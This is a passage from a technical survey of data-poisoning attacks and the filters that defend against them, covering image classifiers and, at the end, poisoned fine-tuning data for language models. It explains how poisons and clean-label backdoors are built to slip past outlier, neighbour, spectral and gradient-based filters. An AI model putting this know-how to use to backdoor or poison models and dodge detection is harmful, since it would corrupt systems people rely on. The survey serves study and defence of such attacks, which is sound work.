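A filter that removes 1% of the class would have a cut-off distance of about 24.3, provided the poisons are too few to affect it. It would remove only about 6% of these poisons. The attacker would have to shift them by about 8.8 before the filter removed half of them.

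Real features are correlated, so 512 numbers may vary like a much smaller number of independent ones. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main axes of the class, the effective number of dimensions for this purpose is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). This equals 512 when all the variances are equal and falls as a few of them come to dominate. The same calculation for three cases gives:

| Effective dimensions | Distance of a clean ship | Distance after a shift of 5 | Poisons removed by a 1% filter | Shift at which the filter removes half |
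|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 44% | 5.2 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 6% | 8.8 |
| 2,048 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 3% | about 12 |

With 50 effective dimensions, the L2-norm filter detects a five-unit shift reasonably well. The shift needed for detection grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so it only doubles when the number of dimensions grows 16-fold.

Correlated features also give an attacker a way to avoid detection. Suppose the class has 50 directions with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 1 unit along that last direction is ten standard deviations, but it raises a typical image's distance from the class mean only from 7.04 to 7.11. If the classifier relies on that direction, the poison can have a large influence. Rescaling every direction by its variance would expose the poison, but 50 images are too few to estimate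 the variances and correlations of 512 features.

The one-class SVM would do no better than the L2-norm filter in the evenly scattered case. For a large class scattered this way, the average radial basis similarity between an image and the class depends only on the image's distance from the centroid. If the SVM weights the examples equally, it therefore ranks images in the same order as the L2-norm filter, whatever the kernel width.

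### Why a collision can look more typical than scattered poisons

The same model may explain why the L2-norm filter did so much better against convex polytope than against feature collision. Suppose frog images scatter around their centroid as ship images do, and the two centroids are 5 units apart. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centroids and labels 99.4% of images correctly. But the average frog is only 23.2 units from the ship centroid, so a 1% filter would pass about 94% of frogs labeled "ship".

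A perfect feature collision puts the poison where the target is, so the poison also scores about 23.2. A poison that moves halfway from its original position to the target scores about 16.2, which puts it closer to the ship centroid than almost any clean ship. The score drops because the original position and the target differ from the centroid in unrelated directions, so averaging them shrinks both differences.

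Scattered poisons are different. If the mean of several poisons coincides with the target, then

average squared distance of the poisons from the centroid = squared distance of the target from the centroid + average squared distance of the poisons from the target.

Any spread around the target therefore makes the poisons look less typical. If an attacker shifts five unrelated ships by the same displacement so that their mean lands on the target, each ends up about 30.8 units from the ship centroid. That is more than ten standard deviations farther out than a normal ship, so the filter would catch all five. To stay within the cut-off of 24.3, the poisons would have to lie within about 7 units of the target on average, but two unrelated ships are about 32 units apart.

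This agrees with the order of the published results but doesn't establish their cause, because the two tests also differed in class size, training method and how the poisons were made. The filter caught far more of the feature collision poisons than the model predicts for perfect collisions, so real features must depart from the model.

### Poisons that act as a group

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate an average from contaminated data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that outliers in high dimensions can shift the average a long way even when nobody can identify them individually. In d dimensions, typical points lie about √d from the true mean. An adversary can put a fraction α of the data at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the average by about α√d. With 512 dimensions and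 10% contamination, the average moves by about 2.3 units.

If the outliers pointed in random directions, their effects would largely cancel. They do harm only when many of them lie in the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", and this raises the variance in that direction. If a fraction α of the points moves the average by δ along some direction, those points must lie an average of about δ/α from the center along it, so they add at least δ²/α to the variance. In the example, that is about 51, against a normal variance of 1. The defender can therefore compute the direction of greatest variance, remove extreme points along it if the variance is abnormally high, and repeat.

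Checking a class's images together can reveal poisons that pass individually. Five collision poisons at the same target, in a class of 50, would raise the variance in the target's direction to roughly 50 times normal. But small samples also produce high variances by chance. With 50 clean images in 512 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts a variance of about 17 times normal in some direction. Five poisons shifted by only 5 units would raise the variance to about 3 times normal, which the defender couldn't distinguish from noise. The guarantees that Diakonikolas and Kane describe for well-behaved data need about d/α² samples, ignoring constants, where d is the dimension and α is the contaminated fraction. For 10% contamination in 512 dimensions, that is about 50,000 samples.

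These methods also aim to protect the estimated mean. Diakonikolas and Kane argue that a defender can safely leave some outliers in place if they have little effect on it. But a few poisons that barely move the class mean may still change the label the model gives one target.

### Attacks designed to pass five filters

In their 2018 study, Koh and colleagues showed how much damage coordinated poisons can do to a classifier. They designed attacks to evade five filters:

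| Filter | What it removes | How the attacks evade it |
|---|---|---|
| L2-norm | points far from their class centroid | place every poison inside the accepted ball |
| Slab | points far from their centroid along the line between centroids | place every poison inside the slab |
| Loss | points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | choose poisons that the poisoned model will fit well |
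| SVD | points far from the low-dimensional subspace that holds most of the data | concentrate the poisons so that the subspace includes them |
| Nearest-neighbour | points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | put several poisons close together |

Adding a few poisons hardly moves a centroid, so an attacker can compute a centroid-based filter's accepted region in advance and search within it. The other three filters are more sensitive to small clusters, so the attacker can evade them by concentrating the poisons.

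Against a two-class linear model, an attacker can concentrate the poison at two points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if a set of poisons can produce certain weights, then copies of two distinct points, one for each class, can produce the same weights with no more poisons in total. The proof allows fractional copies and assumes that the filter's accepted region is fixed and convex. Under the hinge loss, each poison that is misclassified or inside the margin pulls the weights in proportion to its feature vector. Several such poisons with the same label therefore have the same effect on the weights as the same number of copies of their average, which the filter also accepts because the region is convex.

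Averaging also makes the poisons look more typical. The five scattered poisons in the earlier example lie 30.8 from the ship centroid, but their average lies on the target, 23.2 from the centroid. Five copies of the average could exert the same total pull and pass the filter. An attacker restricted to small pixel changes may not be able to make such images, which is one reason feature collision succeeded less often than bullseye polytope on the common benchmark.

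One of the three attacks first chooses the weights the attacker wants the defender to learn, by training a classifier on the clean data together with test examples whose labels have been flipped. The resulting weights misclassify many test examples but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then solves for two points inside the accepted region that will lead training to those weights. On spam data, this attack reached 17% test error after 27 seconds, while an attack that adjusted the poisons by gradient steps took almost five hours.

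The attacker added 3% poisoned data, and the defender removed 5% of each class, so the filter could have removed all the poison. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately and counted only the damage that an attack achieved against all of them. The best attacks raised the spam error from 3% to 24%, as mentioned earlier, and the error on the IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

Earlier attacks that were designed without considering filters failed in the same tests. A filter's success against one of these attacks, such as convex polytope, is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who plans for the filter.

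This result partly carries over to transfer learning. A linear classifier on frozen features has the convex loss that the attacks need, and the filters evaluate each point separately in both settings. Koh and colleagues say that two of their three attacks could be used for a targeted goal without modification, though they tested only attacks on average error.

The error rates from these tests don't carry over to image classifiers. The attacker could choose labels freely and set feature vectors directly, without finding a convincing photograph for each one. The attacks also rely on the defender finding the weights with the lowest training loss, which may not happen when the defender trains a whole neural network.

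### Typicality does limit average harm

The filters' assumption holds up better for average error than these results might suggest. The same kind of attack with up to 3% poison had no appreciable effect on test error on MNIST-1-7, though 3% poison raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. The 2017 certificates had already shown that no attack of that size could do much more on these two datasets. Wang and colleagues likewise found that filters worked very well in online learning when the data had few dimensions and well-separated classes, and that attackers did better when the data had many dimensions and small margins.

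A few poisons should cause only limited harm if the defender can pick the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Adding m poisons causes the original classifier to make at most m extra mistakes, all on the poisons. Any classifier the defender picks instead must make no more mistakes in total, so it can make at most m more mistakes than the original on the clean training data. Koh and colleagues state this as a limit of α/(1 − α) on the added error when poisons make up a fraction α of the data.

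Real training minimizes a substitute such as the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. The argument therefore applies only loosely, and only when the L2-norm filter limits distance.

### Why one target remains exposed

Like the 2017 certificates, this limit on average error does not rule out a targeted attack. With five poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500, the limit still allows up to five extra mistakes on the clean training images.

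A target's classification is easiest to change when the target is near the boundary. In the model with two classes 5 units apart, the clean error rate is 0.62%. Moving the whole boundary 0.2 units towards the frogs raises it only to 0.71%, but every frog within 0.2 units of the old boundary is then classified as a ship. The influence formula also implies that closer targets need fewer poisons. In the earlier two-feature example with 100 training images, the ship at (3, 3) raises the target's score by about 0.05, and the target needs a rise of 1 to cross the boundary. That would take about 19 copies of the ship, while a target at (−0.2, 2) would need about four.

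An average frog is 2.5 units from the boundary. A slight tilt of the boundary can move the target's score by that much and leave almost all other labels unchanged. This works because each frog differs from the frog centroid in its own direction. In 512 dimensions this difference is about 22.6 units long, while other images vary by only about 1 unit along that direction. Moving the entire boundary by 2.5 units would misclassify half of all frogs, which anyone who tested the model would notice.

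| Dimensions | Error before the tilt | Error after a tilt that misclassifies one average frog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.62% | 0.93% |
| 512 | 0.62% | 0.65% |

Changing how the classifier labels one ordinary target does obvious damage in two dimensions, but in 512 dimensions it adds only about three mistakes per 10,000 images. Training on a poison at the target's position pushes the boundary to tilt this way, and a filter that measures distance from the ship centroid would probably pass the poison. The small rise in error is consistent with the very small loss of accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues measured.

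### What correctly labelled examples can do

A clean-label poison's features may lie where the best classifier would predict "frog", so in feature space its label is wrong. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies a stricter case. The true rule belongs to the family of classifiers that the learner considers, and the attacker may add only examples that this rule labels correctly. The attacker knows the training data and the target, and in most of the results may add any number of examples.

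Such an attacker can't raise the overall error much. Every added example is correctly labeled, so a learner that picks a rule consistent with all the data keeps the usual guarantee on average error. But the attacker may still choose which points the learner gets wrong. Blum and colleagues define the attackable rate as the share of test points that an attacker could make the learner misclassify, if the attacker can use a different set of poisons for each point.

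The rate can depend on how the learner chooses between rules that fit equally well. Suppose the task is to find an interval of positive points between 0 and 1, but every point is actually negative. A learner that picks the longest interval containing no known negatives labels that interval positive. To attack an unseen point, the attacker adds correctly labeled negatives everywhere except in the gap around it, until that gap is the longest. The attacker can target any unseen point this way, although the learner mislabels only a small part of the range at any one time. A learner that picks the shortest interval consistent with the data avoids the problem.

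For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate on every distribution if the data can lie right up to the boundary. In the three-dimensional proof, all the training examples are labelled positive and lie on a circle where the boundary cuts a sphere. The attacker draws a second circle that touches the first only at the target and adds correctly labelled negative examples from it. The two circles look alike except for their labels, so the training data don't show which one is the true boundary, and the learner gets the target wrong half the time.

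A gap between the classes makes robust learning possible, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Blum and colleagues prove this for an ordinary support vector machine, even when the attacker adds only one example. For some distribution, keeping the attackable rate to ε requires at least e^(n/128)/(768ε) examples in n dimensions. With 2,048 features and an attackable rate of 1%, that is about 1.2 million examples. With 512 features and the same rate, it is only about seven, so the bound has little practical importance there.

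These proofs don't show that the harmful examples would pass an outlier filter. In the support vector machine proof, all the clean negative examples are at a single point and the poison is far from them, so the L2-norm filter would rank it as the most unusual member of its class. In the proof with two circles, the training data contain no negatives, so a filter could compare the poisons only with one another. The theorems show that correct labels don't protect a chosen target. The argument that typical-looking poisons can work depends instead on the geometry of distance and on experiments.

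Blum and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't depend on detecting poisons, provided the attacker can add at most t of them. The defender splits the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A wrong vote requires at least 5t + 1 wrong classifiers. The poisons can affect at most t blocks, so at least 4t + 1 of the wrong classifiers must have been trained on clean data. The number of training examples needed grows almost in proportion to t. Against five poisons, the defender needs 51 blocks, so a fine-tuning set of 500 images with ten classes would average less than one image per class in each block.

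## What filters gain from labels, gradients or verified examples

The L2-norm and one-class SVM filters compare an image's features only with those of other images with the same label. Other defences use evidence that these two do not: the labels of nearby images from other classes, a direction that several poisons share, the gradients that images produce in training, or a few examples that an expert has checked.

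### Comparing an image with every class

Labels from other classes can make a filter much more effective. In the earlier model with 512 dimensions and two class centroids 5 units apart, a 1% L2-norm filter removes about 6% of frogs labelled "ship". A filter that removes images closer to the other class's centroid than to that of their labelled class would catch 99.4% of these frogs and discard 0.6% of the clean images.

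Deep k-NN, the defence that Peri and colleagues proposed, makes a similar comparison using individual images. For each training image, it takes three steps.

1. Find the k other images with the closest features, whatever their labels.
2. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
3. Remove the image if its own label is not the most common one. If its label ties for first place, keep it.

A ship whose features lie among the frogs has mostly frogs for neighbours, so the filter removes it.

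The poisons also count as one another's neighbours, so k has to be large enough for the frogs to outvote them. If n poisons lie close together among the frogs, each has at most n − 1 other poisons near it, so at least k − (n − 1) of its neighbours are frogs. The frogs are in the majority if k is greater than 2(n − 1). Peri and colleagues recommend a slightly safer rule, that k be more than twice the number of poisons. With five poisons and k = 8, the vote can tie at four ships and four frogs, and the poison stays. With k = 10, at least six neighbours are frogs.

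Aghakhani and colleagues tested the defence against bullseye polytope with classes of 50 images, and the results agree well with this calculation:

| k | Poisons removed, of 5 | Attack success, 5 poisons | Poisons removed, of 10 | Attack success, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 42.5% | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.18 | 20.5% | 4.30 | 49.25% |
| 4 | 3.48 | 14.75% | 3.94 | 46.75% |
| 8 | 4.77 | 1.25% | 5.68 | 31.25% |
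| 10 | 4.97 | 0% | 6.53 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.50 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.91 | 0.25% |

Deep k-NN also discards less clean data than the L2-norm filter. When the attack used five poisons, Deep k-NN removed about 21 clean images out of 500 to stop it, compared with 45 for the L2-norm filter. With ten poisons, it still removed about 21, compared with 90.

A defender who doesn't know the number of poisons can choose a large k, up to a limit. In a class of N images, a clean image has at most N − 1 neighbours with its own label, while an adjacent class can supply N. Once k approaches 2N, the adjacent class can outvote the image's own class. Peri and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times. They recommend setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

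Deep k-NN's developers tested it with k set to the class size. It removed 799 of 800 feature collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. In the convex polytope tests, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images.

### When the neighbours give the wrong answer

The vote depends on having enough correctly labelled frogs near the target. Peri and colleagues found that, with k at twice the class size, the defence began to fail when the target's true class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Copying the smaller class's images until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection, because each copy adds a vote.

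Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's true class. An attacker could arrange this by choosing a target from a rare class. Copying the rare images might help here too, unless the poison class is also small and the defender copies the poisons as well.

The target may also belong to none of the training classes. A face recognition system, for example, may have no class for the person an attacker wants it to admit. The poisons then have no cluster of correctly labelled images around them. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with flower photographs as targets and "ship" as the poison class. With k = 50, a setting that had stopped the attack on ordinary targets, 66% of the attacks on flowers still succeeded. Stopping them all required a k above 150 and the removal of more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

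De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, use class centroids instead of neighbours. For each image, they calculate the mean and variance of every channel at the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. They do the same for each class, then remove any image that is closer to another class than to its labelled class. Their method compares images at many depths of the network, whereas Deep k-NN uses only the last layer's features. It still requires the target to resemble one of the classes, and they say it needs a robustly trained feature extractor.

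### A direction that several poisons share

Spectral methods look for an unusual direction of variation within a class. Tran, Li and Madry introduced the approach for neural networks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects each image's features from one of the network's later layers. For each class, the defender then finds the direction in which the features vary most, removes the images that lie farthest along it, and retrains.

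In one experiment, the attacker added a small mark to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The poisons raised the largest singular value of the bird class, a measure of its spread in the widest direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. Clean and poisoned images had feature vectors of substantially overlapping lengths, so length alone would not have separated them. In the main tests, one round of filtering left at most seven poisons in the data when they made up 10% of a class. When they made up 5%, it left as many as 57, although retraining still cut the attack success rate in that case from 74% to 2%.

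These poisons had wrong labels and shared a visible trigger. A network trained on them learns to respond strongly to the trigger because the trigger predicts the label, and that response makes the poisons stand out. In linear transfer learning, the frozen extractor has never trained on the poisons, so it hasn't learned to amplify what they have in common. Feature collision poisons should still be shifted in a common direction, but in a class of 50, chance variation can hide all but large shifts.

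### Gradients

For the two-class logistic classifier described earlier, the gradient of an image's loss is −y · p · u, where u is the image's position and p measures how badly its label fits. A poison that passes a distance filter may still have an unusually large p, and so a large gradient.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman proposed EPIC in 2022. As Han and colleagues describe it, EPIC clusters the training examples by gradient and, as training continues, drops those that are isolated from the rest. It needs no verified examples.

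Attackers can use gradients too. If g is the sum of the poisons' gradients and g_t is the gradient of the target's loss when labelled "ship", a small training step of size η on the poisons changes that loss by about −η(g_t · g). The gradient matching attack alters the poisons' pixels to minimize

1 − (g_t · g) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g‖),

which makes the two gradients point in the same direction. Each step that teaches the model the poisons' correct labels then also teaches it that the target is a ship.

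The poisons' features don't have to be close to the target's, so De Gaspari and colleagues warn that filters based on the last layer's features may miss the poisons. The attack also works when the victim trains a network from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues report that it succeeded in 26% of such trials on CIFAR-10 in the common benchmark, while the three attacks designed for transfer learning succeeded in less than 3%.

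### A few verified examples

SAGE, a method Han and colleagues published in 2026, starts from a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the default set has 20 clean images (two from each class) and two poisons.

The defender first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images of the same class have similar features. SAGE then compares each unverified image with the verified ones. If sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image and verified example j, the poison score is

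(sum of exp(τsⱼ) over the verified poisons) / (sum of exp(τsⱼ) over all verified examples).

The number τ is learned in training and controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. An image that resembles all 22 examples equally scores 2/22, or 0.09. An image with one similarity to every poison and another to every clean example reaches 0.5 when the first exceeds the second by ln(10)/τ. The paper gives τ as both 13.0 and 3.5 for what seems to be the same configuration, so the required difference could be about 0.18 or 0.65.

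The clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when every class was represented. With random examples, it also needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find most of the remaining poisons.

Getting even two verified poisons may be hard. If 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who made no mistakes would have to inspect 200 random images on average to find two. If experts missed 86% of poisons, as in the annotator study mentioned earlier, they would have to inspect about 1,400. When an attack uses only five poisons, finding two by hand leaves three for SAGE to detect.

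### Seven attacks and the poisons each defence found

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three targeted attacks and four backdoor attacks. For the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, they placed 500 poisons among 50,000 training images and ran 20 trials at each perturbation budget of 8, 16 and 22 on the 255-point brightness scale. The victim used transfer learning for feature collision and bullseye polytope, and trained from scratch for gradient matching. Each cell below gives the average number of poisons found, the total number of images removed and the remaining attack success rate.

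| Attack and budget | Success, no defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15% | 490 / 995 / 0% | 34 / 221 / 0% | 37 / 1,000 / 15% | 388 / 9,192 / 0% |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25% | 497 / 769 / 0% | 85 / 273 / 10% | 42 / 1,000 / 25% | 454 / 9,190 / 0% |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35% | 496 / 831 / 0% | 115 / 303 / 10% | 30 / 1,000 / 35% | 374 / 9,196 / 0% |
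| Bullseye polytope, 8 | 100% | 500 / 847 / 0% | 65 / 252 / 20% | 70 / 1,000 / 25% | 448 / 9,243 / 10% |
| Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% | 496 / 832 / 0% | 176 / 363 / 0% | 84 / 1,000 / 35% | 481 / 9,237 / 15% |
| Bullseye polytope, 22 | 95% | 500 / 858 / 0% | 219 / 406 / 10% | 105 / 1,000 / 40% | 427 / 9,290 / 0% |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 482 / 844 / at most 5% | 19 / 205 / 10% | 24 / 1,000 / 20% | 58 / 19,405 / 10% |
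| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 480 / 897 / 5% | 39 / 225 / 10% | 51 / 1,000 / 40% | 60 / 20,174 / 5% |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% | 496 / 827 / at most 5% | 56 / 242 / 5% | 59 / 1,000 / 60% | 57 / 20,002 / 5% |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting. Unlike the other defences, it had two verified poisons as examples of what to look for. With only 20 trials, an observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

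Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a small clean subset. Han and colleagues instead used its ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, so their results may understate how well it works for its intended purpose. They also tested Confusion Training, which adds randomly mislabelled clean images so that the model fits the poisons but not the clean data. With Confusion Training, attack success rates were 5% to 20% for feature collision, 25% to 70% for bullseye polytope and 10% to 15% for gradient matching.

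In transfer learning, EPIC removed about 18% of the dataset and caught 374 to 481 poisons. Removing as many images at random would have caught about 92, so gradients clearly helped. Against gradient matching, EPIC removed about 40% of the images but caught fewer than 60 poisons, when random removal would have caught about 200. This is probably because gradient matching constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients, so the individual gradients need not be isolated.

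In the gradient matching experiments, deep k-NN removed only 205 images (0.4% of the data) at the smallest budget, yet test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, more than so small a removal should cause. The defended and undefended models may have been trained with different settings, which could also explain some of the drop in attack success. Han and colleagues report no control that removes images at random, which would separate the effect of the filter from that of the training settings.

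Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The victim model was trained from scratch on data containing 250 bullseye polytope poisons, of which SAGE found 126, EPIC 87, Deep k-NN 78 and Meta-Sift 13. EPIC discarded about 40,000 of the 100,000 images and left the attack success rate at 30%, the same as with no defence. Deep k-NN reduced it to 20%.

### 799 of 800, or 34 of 500

Deep k-NN found 99.9% of the feature collision poisons in Peri and colleagues' test, but only 7% in Han and colleagues' smallest-budget test. Both tests set k to 5,000, the number of images per class, so the choice of k doesn't explain the gap. Nobody has tested the cause directly, so the following explanations are inferences.

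The perturbation budget probably matters. Peri and colleagues penalized large pixel changes but set no strict limit on them, and they began each poison with a faint copy of the target blended in. Han and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8. When they raised the limit to 22, Deep k-NN's recall rose from 7% to 23% for feature collision and from 13% to 44% for bullseye polytope. Recall was still far below 99.9%, so the budget can't be the whole explanation.

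The attacks also differed in strength. Peri and colleagues kept only sets of poisons that had already succeeded, whereas only three of the 20 feature collision attacks in the newer test succeeded without a defence. De Gaspari and colleagues report that failed poisons overlap with clean images of their own class, while effective ones lie among images of the target's true class. Most of a failed poison's neighbours would therefore be ships, so Deep k-NN would keep it. But bullseye polytope succeeded in all 20 trials at the smallest budget, and Deep k-NN still found only 13% of those poisons.

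The feature extractor may explain the rest. Peri and colleagues trained theirs to convergence on the clean images before adding any poisons, so the clean images formed tight clusters and the poisons were the only images the network hadn't seen. Han and colleagues don't state which extractor supplied the features for Deep k-NN. In their test, Deep k-NN discarded about 187 clean images in every setting, or less than 0.4%, so almost every clean image had mostly neighbours of its own class. An extractor trained on different classes would be unlikely to separate CIFAR-10 so well. If the features came from a network trained on the poisoned data, that network may have learned to place the poisons among the ships, where a vote among neighbours can't detect them.

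Some attacks failed even when recall was low. With Deep k-NN, none of the 20 feature collision attacks succeeded at the smallest budget, although about 466 of the 500 poisons stayed in the data. This is weak evidence for the defence, since only three attacks had succeeded without it. In the more informative bullseye polytope test, with a budget of 16, Deep k-NN found only 35% of the poisons, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The filter may have removed the few poisons that mattered most. Recall is a poor measure on its own because it counts every poison equally.

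### Clean-label backdoors

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint pattern, only to correctly labelled images of the class being poisoned, such as ships. Narcissus, one such attack, uses a pattern that covers the whole image. The three Wicked Oddities attacks use existing triggers but choose which images to poison, since some images have more effect than others.

Han and colleagues poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. These are the attack success rates over all test images from the other classes:

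| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |

Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE, a spectral method, rescales the features by a robust estimate of their normal variation before looking for unusual directions. Both worked well against Narcissus, but SPECTRE had little effect on Wicked-BadNets, and Activation Clustering had almost none on any of the Wicked attacks. The three Wicked attacks succeeded least often against FLARE, which clusters images by abnormal activity across all layers, but the resulting models were only 46% to 55% accurate. SAGE kept accuracy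 at about 93% or higher, but the Wicked attacks still succeeded between a quarter and almost half of the time.

A defender who has only the trained model has less to go on. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, tried to identify the poison class of a Narcissus backdoor from a model's weights and a small set of clean images. They wanted a test that would work without knowing the type of attack, and all three of their candidates failed:

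- **Smallest trigger.** For each class, they searched for the smallest patch that would make the model assign clean images to it. A backdoor should make this patch unusually small for the poison class. But every class had a small patch, and the poison class ranked sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.
- **Ease of adaptation.** They trained a small add-on to the network for each class and measured how closely the changes aligned with the existing weights. The poison class deviated from the median by 0.8 to 1.4 on a standardized scale, but a clean model produced a deviation of 2.08 by chance.
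- **Consistency.** They repeated the measurement with different sets of artificial images. On one network, the poison class scored −1.02, +0.74 and −0.57, so the apparent signal changed sign and mostly averaged out.

Arazzi and Nocera conclude that the attack's traces are too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Their tests cover one attack on one dataset and examine weights instead of training images, so they don't rule out a detectable trace in the images. SAGE cut the same attack's success rate to 13%, which suggests that the images do contain a detectable trace, at least for a defender who already has two poisons to compare with.

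### Adversarial training as an alternative to filtering

A developer can also leave the poisons in the data and make the feature extractor less sensitive to small changes in pixels. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for the small perturbation that most increases the model's loss on an image, then trains on the perturbed image. Peri and colleagues found that extractors trained this way stopped 98.6% of convex polytope attacks, almost as many as Deep k-NN. But average test accuracy fell to 85%, from 94% with ordinary training. They suggest that Deep k-NN is better unless the developer also needs protection against altered inputs at test time.

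### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in these targeted attacks did not design their poisons to evade the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker could beat Deep k-NN simply by placing extra poisons close to the existing ones, so that the poisons' label wins the vote among the nearest neighbours. The attacker would need fewer extra poisons if the target came from a rare class, or from no class in the training set.

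SAGE is harder to attack directly. Han and colleagues consider an attacker who makes the poisons less similar to the verified poisons, or more similar to the verified clean images. The attacker would not know which examples the expert will verify, and may not have the extractor's weights. These obstacles give only partial protection, because the attacker could train substitute extractors on CIFAR-100 and hope that poisons made with them carry over to the real one.

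An attacker who makes the poisons different from one another is a more serious threat. SAGE assumes that two known poisons resemble the unknown ones, and this attack would undermine that assumption whichever examples the expert verified. Han and colleagues expect each poison to be less effective when the poisons are more diverse, but they haven't measured the trade-off. Convex polytope and bullseye polytope attacks already allow some diversity.

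Arazzi and Nocera tested backdoors planted by an informed attacker, who controlled all of training and added a penalty that kept the model's internal measurements close to those of a clean model. Some backdoors escaped detection, but only if the trigger spread across the image, and brief retraining on clean data could then usually erase the backdoor. With one trigger that covered the whole image, the attack success rate swung between 0% and 100% during retraining and never settled. A defender could save the model while the backdoor was inactive, but would need a way to tell when that was.

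## Outlier filtering of fine-tuning data for language models

Developers often adapt a pretrained language model by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses, which is another form of transfer learning. The image tests suggest only by analogy that outlier filters would have similar trouble with poisoned text. A limited search found no study that ran the L2-norm filter or the one-class SVM filter on a language model's fine-tuning data. Researchers have tested related filters. Some caught every poison when the poisons shared a trigger and a fixed response, but most of the filters missed poisons that read like ordinary examples.

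### What changes when the data are text

A filter still needs a vector for each example. The defender can get it from a separate encoder, which turns the text into a single vector called a text embedding, or from the language model's own internal activations, called hidden states. The vector can represent the instruction, the response or both.

Most fine-tuning sets have no class labels, so there are no class centroids. A defender could compute one centroid for the whole dataset, but distance from it would mostly measure how rare a topic is. If 90% of the examples are maths questions and 10% are recipes, the overall centroid is nine times as far from the centre of the recipes as from the centre of the maths questions. The filter would tend to discard recipes first and keep a poison written as a maths question. Grouping the examples by topic would fix this, but the slab filter and Deep k-NN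 would still lack the class labels they need.

A poisoned language model might praise a particular politician, leak other people's data or write insecure code, rather than give one input the wrong label. With a frozen image extractor, the filter measures distance in the same space where the classifier separates the classes. If the filter for a language model uses a separate text encoder, it measures distance in a different space, and fine-tuning also changes the language model itself. Distance is therefore a weaker guide to what the model will learn from an example.

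A one-class model is easier to adapt because it needs only normal examples. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) fits a one-class SVM to the embeddings of 60 trusted rules, with ν = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and flags rules that score too low. The rules are part of a knowledge base that a language model uses when it answers, not part of its fine-tuning data.

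That kernel may be too narrow for text the SVM hasn't seen. Each embedding has 768 numbers, which the method standardizes. If each then has a variance of 1, two typical rules have a squared distance of about 1,536 and a similarity of exp(−153.6), which is effectively zero. The SVM would therefore flag any rule that wasn't nearly identical to a trusted one. This might suit a fixed rule book, but fine-tuning data consist mostly of new text.

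### The closest test of a one-class filter

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three text anomaly detectors on poisoned fine-tuning data. The attacker contributes poisoned records to a crowdsourced dataset so that the finished model will reveal other contributors' questions. The dataset had 5,040 clean records and 100 poisons. On one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the attacker could recover 8.4% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4% without the poisons.

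CVDD, the detector most like a one-class SVM, learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE learns from self-supervised tasks on words and sequences, and SIK converts embeddings into sparse features. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of texts after duplicates had gone, so random removal would have caught about 2% of the poisons. Poison recall was:

| Detector | Instructions only | Responses only | Both together |
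|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

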